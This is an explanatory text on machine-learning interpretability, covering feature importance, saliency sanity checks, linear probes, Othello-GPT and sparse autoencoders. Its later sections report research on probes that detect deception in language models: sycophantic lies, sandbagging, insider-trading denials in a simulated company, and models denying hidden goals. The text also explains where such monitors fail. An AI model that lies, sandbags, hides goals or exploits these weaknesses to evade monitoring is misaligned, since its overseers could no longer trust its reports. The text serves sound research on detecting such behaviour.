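Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model. To find out what a raise of one unit would do, the applicant needs the output for an income of 7, which is 3 under model A and 5.5 under model B. If she expects a raise between 0 and 2, the bank could try 100 random amounts and count how many improve her priority. The margin of error would be at most about ten percentage points, however complicated the model is. This requires access to the model, which anyone who can compute marginal SHAP scores already has. Somebody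 also has to decide what happens to the other inputs when income changes.

### Saliency maps and randomised networks

Attribution scores for an image are usually displayed as a *saliency map*, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. Nobody can list in advance which pixels a network ought to use, so people tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is risky, because an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

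"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change substantially. The second test trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels memorises its training images and can only guess on new ones.

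The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation's output barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The method still highlighted most of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

Results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed almost at random as soon as randomisation began, and the rank correlation between signed scores dropped to zero. A viewer who saw only pixel brightness could have mistaken the map of a largely random network for a real explanation.

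Later researchers disputed what failing a sanity check means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect.

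Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. They accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can distinguish good methods from bad ones.

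Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods can also pass the randomisation test for bad reasons. A map of pure random noise does extremely well because two such maps never resemble each other. They also compared the results with a test that blurs parts of an image and checks whether the model's output changes most when the highest-scoring parts are blurred. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on that test, the reverse of their order on the randomisation test.

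Part of their explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake in either case. This gives good reason to expect some similarity after partial randomisation, but it can't easily explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection could explain that.

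Researchers still use the test, with some adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops one measure of similarity between maps because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classifying layer was randomised, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, compared with 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that much of a SmoothGrad map reflects low-level image structure rather than what the classifier learned. But when the whole network was randomised, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.26, close to Grad-CAM's 0.18. If image structure alone had produced the maps, the correlation should have stayed high, so the intact lower layers may account for much of the earlier similarity.

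*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. Given the later criticism, even "necessary" seems too strong unless the task leads a trained network and a random one to use different parts of the input.

### From a score to the data

The analyst who fitted a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals wanted to know which conditions are associated with high demand, but permutation importance and LOCO ranked them differently. Ewald and colleagues resolve the conflict by working out what an analyst can conclude from each score about the data-generating process. In the table, a "best" model is one whose expected error is as low as the available inputs allow.

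| Score is not zero | What follows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The input is associated with the outcome | Among cases with the same outcome, the input is unrelated to the other inputs |
| Error reduction from a model with only this input | The input is associated with the outcome | The model is the best one |
| LOCO | The input adds information to all the others | The full and refitted models are both the best ones |
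| Conditional feature importance | The input adds information to all the others | None, if the replacement values are right |

The condition for permutation importance is unlikely to hold for the bicycle data, because temperature, season and month are closely related even among days with the same number of rentals. An input could therefore rank near the top without being associated with rentals. LOCO supports a firmer conclusion if the forest is close to the best model. In that case, inputs with clearly non-zero LOCO scores, such as temperature, season and day of the week, each help predict rentals even when all the other inputs are known.

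An input can have one of these two kinds of association with the outcome and entirely lack the other. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone predicts the outcome better than chance, but together they determine it. Ewald and colleagues stress that no score can reveal more than one type of association, so the question of which input is "most important" has no answer until the analyst specifies the type.

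A zero score is harder to interpret. If deliveries take 30 minutes on average every day but vary more at weekends, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict 30 minutes regardless of the day. The day then has an importance of zero, although it affects how long people might wait. A zero score does rule out an association under some conditions, which include having the best possible model and a loss that rewards predicting the whole range of outcomes correctly.

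All of these results concern whether a score is zero. They don't show that an input with twice the score has twice the influence in the world, or even that it has more influence than one with a lower score. For LOCO, the size of the score measures how much accuracy would be lost without the input, but that isn't what most people mean by influence.

Ewald and colleagues also simulated data in which the outcome depended on two inputs, X4 and X5. Two others, X1 and X2, were almost identical and had nothing to do with the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in new data, yet it contained the term 0.36 × X1 − 0.36 × X2. This term has little effect on the model's predictions because X1 and X2 nearly cancel out in every case in the data.

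Shuffling X1 destroys the cancellation. This term alone then adds 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26, to the squared error, which was originally about 0.01. Permutation importance therefore counted both inputs as relevant. The scores are faithful to the model, which does respond to each input, but a scientist would be wrong to take them as evidence about the outcome. LOCO and conditional feature importance correctly identified X5 as the only input that added information to all the others. They left out X4, which directly affects the outcome, because another input was a close copy of it.

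### How good does the model have to be?

Most of these guarantees assume a best possible model, which nobody can be sure of having. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without one. They wanted to make importance scores more reliable for biomedical research, where a wrong ranking could lead a company to test the wrong drug target. They focused on a model's *excess risk*, the amount by which its expected error exceeds that of the best possible model.

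LOCO is the difference between two models' errors, so excess risk in either model distorts the score. In the first bank example, income's true LOCO score was 0.19. Suppose the full model has an excess risk of 0.09 and the refitted one 0.02. The estimate is then 0.19 + 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.12. Testing on more cases would not remove this error, because it comes from the models. Paillard and colleagues argue that for complex models this error is usually larger than the error from a limited test set.

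The bank could train ten pairs of models and average their scores, but if each pair has the same flaws on average, the average score will still be about 0.12. If the bank instead averages the models' predictions, their mistakes partly cancel out. With ten models whose mistakes are independent, the excess risks fall to 0.009 and 0.002, and the LOCO score becomes 0.183. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Still, for squared error, the averaged model always has a lower excess risk than its members do on average, unless they all make the same predictions. Paillard and colleagues report that this approach gave more accurate scores on standard benchmarks, and they applied it to protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large health database.

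*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging the scores instead. The choice doesn't affect an applicant's individual marginal SHAP scores, but averaging error-based scores makes them more stable but no less biased.

A model's errors distort its importance scores, but Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* that an inaccurate model's rankings can still be useful, depending on why the model is inaccurate. They made random forests worse either by removing cases or by removing inputs, starting with the most important inputs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

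In three artificial data sets with 20 independent inputs, removing cases made the importance ranking deteriorate quickly once the AUC fell below about 0.8, but removing inputs left the order of the remaining ones intact even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. In one comparison, importance scores differed clearly between inputs in forests trained on only ten inputs (AUC 0.62) but barely differed in forests trained on only ten cases, even though those forests had a higher AUC (0.68).

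This fits Paillard and colleagues' analysis. Removing inputs increases the error of even the best possible model, so a forest trained on plenty of cases can still have a low excess risk. Excess risk rises when the forest is trained on fewer cases, because the fitted model gets worse while the best possible model stays the same.

The results on real data were less clear. In three of six medical data sets, rankings changed less when inputs were removed than when cases were removed, and in the other three the reverse was true. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues first removed strongly correlated inputs, the results generally moved towards the pattern in the artificial data, so correlation probably explains much of the difference between the real and artificial data.

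The medical results also don't show whether the rankings are valid. Nobody knows the true order of importance in those data, so the researchers compared each ranking with the one from the full data set, which could itself be wrong. In the Bank of England simulation, correlated inputs led to poor rankings even with 50,000 rows.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A feature importance ranking can faithfully describe a model that is accurate on the data at hand, yet give no information about the disease the model was built to detect. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Half of the images come from hospital A, where 40 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 5 per cent do. Each hospital stamps its own mark in the corner of its images. The model has learned to use only this mark, so it predicts a 40 per cent chance of pneumonia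 for every image from A and a 5 per cent chance for every image from B.

The model's average squared error is about 0.144. Shuffling the stamps raises it to 0.205, while altering the lungs leaves it unchanged. The stamp comes first in the ranking and everything else scores zero, which faithfully describes the model.

Unlike X1 and X2 in Ewald and colleagues' simulation, the stamp is associated with the outcome, so seeing it helps predict whether a patient has pneumonia. A researcher who checked the conditions in the table would find no reason to distrust the stamp, because those conditions concern associations in the data. This association exists because of which patients go to which hospital. At a third hospital that uses A's stamp but has few pneumonia patients, the model would predict a 40 per cent risk for everybody.

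An auditor would find this ranking very useful because it immediately shows that the model relies on the stamp. A medical researcher who trusted it as a guide to pneumonia would be misled, though few people would mistake a stamp for a sign of disease. The danger is greater when a shortcut looks medically plausible. If hospital A's scanner produced slightly brighter images of the lungs, the model could use that brightness to identify the hospital. A saliency map would then highlight the lungs, and a doctor might conclude that the model had learned to recognise pneumonia.

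### Why a score does not show causation

Changing an input and rerunning the model shows only how that input affects the model's output. To predict the bank's decision after a real rise in income, an applicant also needs to know how her income affects the other inputs. Even then, the bank would not know whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

Scores that describe the data have a different limitation, which is that they can't show on their own whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Suppose income and repayment each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In one world, income affects repayment, and repayment = 0.6 × income + noise. In another, a history of reliable repayment helps people get better jobs, and income = 0.6 × repayment + noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 0.64, both worlds produce the same distribution of data, with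 a correlation of 0.6. Any model fitted to these data, and any importance score computed from them, would be the same in both worlds. But raising everybody's income by 1 would increase repayment by 0.6 in the first world and have no effect on it in the second.

A better model or a more careful score can't solve this problem, because the information is missing from the data. Ewald and colleagues make the same point with the example of a doctor who finds that certain symptoms are strongly associated with a disease. The symptoms are good predictors, but treating them doesn't cure the disease.

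An experiment can supply the missing information. The bank could give a random selection of borrowers extra money and see whether more of them repay. Without an experiment, the bank has to assume a direction of cause and effect, and assume that it has measured everything that affects both income and repayment, such as unstable work. It would have to justify those assumptions using what it knows about its borrowers.

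## If a concept can be read out of a model, does the model use it?

To look inside a language model for a concept such as falsehood, researchers usually train a probe. Suppose staff at the online shop compare 1,000 of the assistant's messages with the order records and label each one true or false. They also save the activations h that the model computes at one layer as it finishes each message. A linear probe, in the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, gives each message a probability of being false:

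p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the activations, w is a list of weights, one per neuron, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model. The staff then score the probe on new messages by accuracy or AUC, where random guessing scores an AUC of 0.5.

If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time, there are at least four possible explanations:

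- The model represents whether the message is false and uses this in choosing its words.
- The activations contain the information, but nothing later in the model depends on it.
- The probe has learned the task itself. The activations hold the message and the order record, and the probe has learned to compare them.
- The probe has found something that goes along with falsehood. If most of the false messages were about late parcels, it may be detecting late parcels.

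### Control tasks and selectivity

A model computes its activations from its input, so a powerful enough probe could work out from them almost anything it could work out from the text itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so "cat" might get label 37 wherever it appears. No language model could have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

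A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results in per cent. Its last row is for a network with ELMo's word vectors but random weights in the layers that combine words into a context.

| Probe | Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | First layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
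| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | First layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, did not reliably improve selectivity.

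The control task suggests that ELMo's second layer had learned more about parts of speech than an older check, probing an untrained network, would indicate. By that check, the layer would seem to have learned almost nothing, since the probe's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than with random weights. But words are easier to identify in the untrained network than in the second layer, and a probe that can identify a word can usually guess its part of speech. In the second layer, the probe probably relied more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

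Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the control task doesn't isolate the probe completely. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was right on 74 per cent of random labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe contributes to success on a random task. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this doubt, because the same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task with one layer and 65.2 per cent with another.

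Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a step's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes with labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC.

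### What the text already gives away

A control task doesn't detect a probe that has found a correlate of the concept, such as late parcels. One test is to see how well the input predicts the label without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling, and measures how much of the gap a probe closes:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

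Garg applied this to published probes that predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. For places around the world, the probe for the largest model explained 91 per cent of the variance, while short strings of letters from the place names explained 61 per cent. With the ceiling set at 1, the probe closed (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77 per cent, of the gap between the letters and the ceiling. For places in New York City, the letters explained 33 per cent and the probe 36 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Names there often include a borough or a street number, which helps the letters predict location. Since the probe did not clearly do better than the letters, it gives no good evidence that the model has a map of the city.

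The other main test is to try the probe on data where the correlation no longer holds, such as false messages about refunds. Weakening the correlation in the training data also helps. In experiments with artificial sentences, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement*) found that probes begin to degrade when two concepts have a correlation above about 0.5.

### Removing the information

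A probe can pass all these tests even if the model ignores the information it reads. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights w, the activations become

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

This sets the activity along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). One removal is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, removed its direction, trained another, and so on. The first five probes all worked well on every kind of statement the researchers tried. An amnesic experiment repeats this training and removal until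 new probes do no better than chance, then runs the rest of the model on what remains.

Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probing accuracy did not predict how much the model's performance suffered when they removed it. Deleting any set of directions does some damage, so the effect should be compared with that of deleting the same number of random directions. If the shop's probe had really found late parcels rather than falsehood, removing its direction would change what the assistant wrote about late parcels, and the staff might wrongly conclude that the assistant used a concept of falsehood. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may still use the concept, because the information may survive in a form that a linear probe can't read, or later layers may work it out again.

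### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks instead how sensitive the output is to a concept. To study whether stripes matter to an image classifier's recognition of zebras, one collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's direction, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector v. For each zebra photograph x, one then computes

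S(x) = ∇F(h(x)) · v

where F is the function that turns the layer's activations h(x) into the score for "zebra", and ∇F is its gradient. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x):

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

The TCAV score depends on which pictures define the concept. Suppose the layer has two neurons, one for stripes and one for fabric, and the gradient at every zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.6), so activating the fabric neuron lowers the zebra score. Varied pictures of stripes might give v = (1, 0) and S = 0.5, for a TCAV score of 1. If most of the pictures were of striped shirts, v might be (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18, and the TCAV score would be 0, even though the network and the zebra photographs are the same.

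Kim and colleagues recommend training the vector many times against different random pictures and rejecting the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. This catches vectors that are mostly noise, but it wouldn't rule out the influence of the shirts, because every run would include the same ones. TCAV also counts only the sign of S(x), so the score can be 1 whether stripes matter a great deal or hardly at all.

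### The Othello network

The best-known attempt to show both that a concept can be read out of a network and that the network uses it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", with no board or rules. The model's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A copy trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent, so it can't simply have memorised games.

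Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated form.

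Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. When they changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", for the player about to move and the opponent, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The reason is that a black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" on the next turn. If a network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", black and white discs each produce +1 on half the turns and −1 on the rest. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine this number with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. On average, about 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score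 about 76 per cent, close to what the linear probe achieved.

Garg's floor supports this account. A classifier based on who placed each disc, ignoring all later changes of colour, gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black-or-white probe got only 74 per cent right in Garg's tests. The "mine or yours" probe got 99 per cent right, which closed 92 per cent of the gap between its own floor and a perfect score.

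To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They had to edit several successive layers because later layers otherwise restored some of the original board. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. It also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in training.

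Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" made the network treat an occupied square as free, with 0.02 errors. The probe is unlikely to have learned the task by itself, because its directions control the network's moves so precisely.

### Is it a world model?

Li and colleagues describe a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the data. Othello-GPT has an internal representation that tracks the board and affects its moves, but it may not compute the board as a person would. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network's legal-move predictions were often settled before the layer where the whole board became readable. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, leaving 0.11 errors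 on average, so the network probably uses the board alongside some quicker methods.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network works out even the board from many local rules. One is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Single neurons in three of the layers almost perfectly recognised 75 per cent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. A comment on the report replies that a network of this type may have no neater option. When it processes a move, it can't look up the finished board from the previous move, because it finishes each board only in its later layers.

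Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a website that grades published claims about neural networks, objects that "world model" implies more than "linearly decodable". That is true, but the edits also show more than decodability. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) is more precise about what they show. It discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows that language models build world models. It accepts that the edits show that a representation of the board plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling this a "world model" adds no evidence of anything further, such as understanding.

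Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, so the result isn't limited to one network. But they trained those models on Othello too. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so a short program can compute the right answer for every square, which isn't possible for concepts like truth and deception.

### Probes for truth

A probe for truth learns from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". Sometimes the wording alone is enough to tell them apart. Garg found that a classifier that saw only words and letters got 97 to 99 per cent right on statements comparing two numbers. But when the classifier was trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance, while published probes got 97 per cent right on the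 same test. Those probes must rely on something that the two kinds of statement share beyond their wording.

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones can detect something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer model, the probes had near-perfect scores on the simple statements but an AUC of almost 0 on the negated ones, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce these scores. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. For arithmetic, or for counting how many cities in a list are in Germany, truth became readable only in later layers, and probes transferred worse as the number of steps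 grew.

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely, using statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a direction that also covers sycophantic lies exists, but training only on ordinary true and false statements doesn't find it.

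They also tested whether a smaller model uses these directions, by adding them to its activations as it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, changing the odds by about 5 and 7 per cent. Still, the direction that best predicts truth across all the data may not be one the model uses to answer questions, or it may mix truth with sycophancy, as Ying and colleagues suggest.

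### Probes for deception

The shop wants an alarm, so it needs a probe that tracks false messages, whether or not the assistant uses the same direction. Early results were promising. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that in 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and that the probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of deception.

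Training on a narrower set of lies gives worse results. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe only on role-play. It scored 0.87 when a model in a simulated company confirmed or denied insider trading, 0.71 on the model's reports about its trades, and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Separate probes, each trained on one of these tasks, scored 0.95, 0.94 and 0.87 respectively. So the activations contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

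Researchers disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models also works on others, though only for small models that had been told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, explained 71 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results.

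A probe's failure can also be mistaken for a discovery about the model. Jayabahu trained models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 as a detector of the true bit and 0.994 as a detector of the answer the model should give. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, read the true bit perfectly, so the first probe's low score wasn't evidence that the model had hidden the truth internally. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well probes read truths that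 a model has to work out.

The strongest recent results come from much broader training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. In most of these, the assistant contradicts something earlier in the text, just as the shop's false parcel messages contradict the order record.

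They then tested the probes on lies that even a powerful probe could not detect from the text alone. They had two models with different hidden goals deny having the same goal, in conversations with the same structure, so the same words were a lie from one model and true from the other. A large nonlinear probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

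Two models' activations might differ for reasons unrelated to lying, but such differences can't explain why the probes could also pick out a single model's true goal from among other goals, with an AUC of up to 0.997. A probe might still do this by detecting that a goal is familiar from training. Hollinsworth and colleagues often ask the model afterwards whether it answered truthfully, fill in "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and subtract one of the probe's scores from the other. The subtraction cancels out anything that a familiar topic adds equally to both scores.

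## How are internal features found and named, and how far can the names be trusted?

A probe can find a concept only if researchers have already thought of it and labelled examples. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations without labels, and it produces a long list of directions that they then have to name.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations x at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The SAE rebuilds each x from a few directions in two steps. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an *encoder* first computes how active each feature i is:

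fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and cᵢ is a constant. The maximum turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either silent or positively active. A *decoder* then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, plus a fixed list of constants b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

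‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given token. It includes each direction's length, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k most active features.

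Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The model adds (1, 0) to the activations for any word that starts with S, and (0, 1) for the word "short". The activations are then (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short". An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds "short" exactly, as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). The penalty is 2λ. Real SAEs have many more features than the layer has neurons.

A learned feature has encoder weights and a constant, which determine when it is active, and a direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activations. The loss does not measure meaning, so training leaves the feature unnamed.

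Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The SAEs' reconstructions of the layer's activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so the features may miss up to about a third of what the layer computed. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million to name.

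### Writing and scoring labels

To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts have in common. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might get the label "mathematics". SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but researchers usually inspect only about a hundred by hand (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*). A language model therefore writes most labels, and the same model or another one scores them.

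Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes three common ways to score a label. In *simulation*, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activity on every token of some text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In *detection*, the language model judges whether each passage contains anything that fits the label. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the language model judges whether those tokens fit the label. Detection and fuzzing come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which presents an open-source feature-labelling system from the research group EleutherAI.

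Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on passages where the feature is active and the accuracy on passages where it is not. A typical fuzzing test on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has twenty active passages and five inactive ones. Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 80 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

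A feature with high balanced accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the online shop's assistant sends 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them deceptive, and the "deception" feature is active on 80 per cent of the deceptive messages and 2 per cent of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.89. But each day it would flag 16 deceptive messages and about 200 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

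Chen found that some tests can be passed without reading the label. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the software marks only the more strongly activating tokens in an active passage. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens have any activity in the active passages. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has exactly that fixed number of marks. On 500 features of the small language model GPT-2, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the labels. This rule needed the fixed number as an input, but a version that used only the marks still scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

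The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. Their answers did not follow the number of marks, and removing the clue did not change the score of the one model Chen retested. Chen also did not show that published comparisons between features are wrong. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence by itself that a label is right if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label, and checking that the score collapses when the labels are shuffled. Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes uses the same idea. One scoring model passed the shuffling check on ordinary stretches of text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the real activity of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

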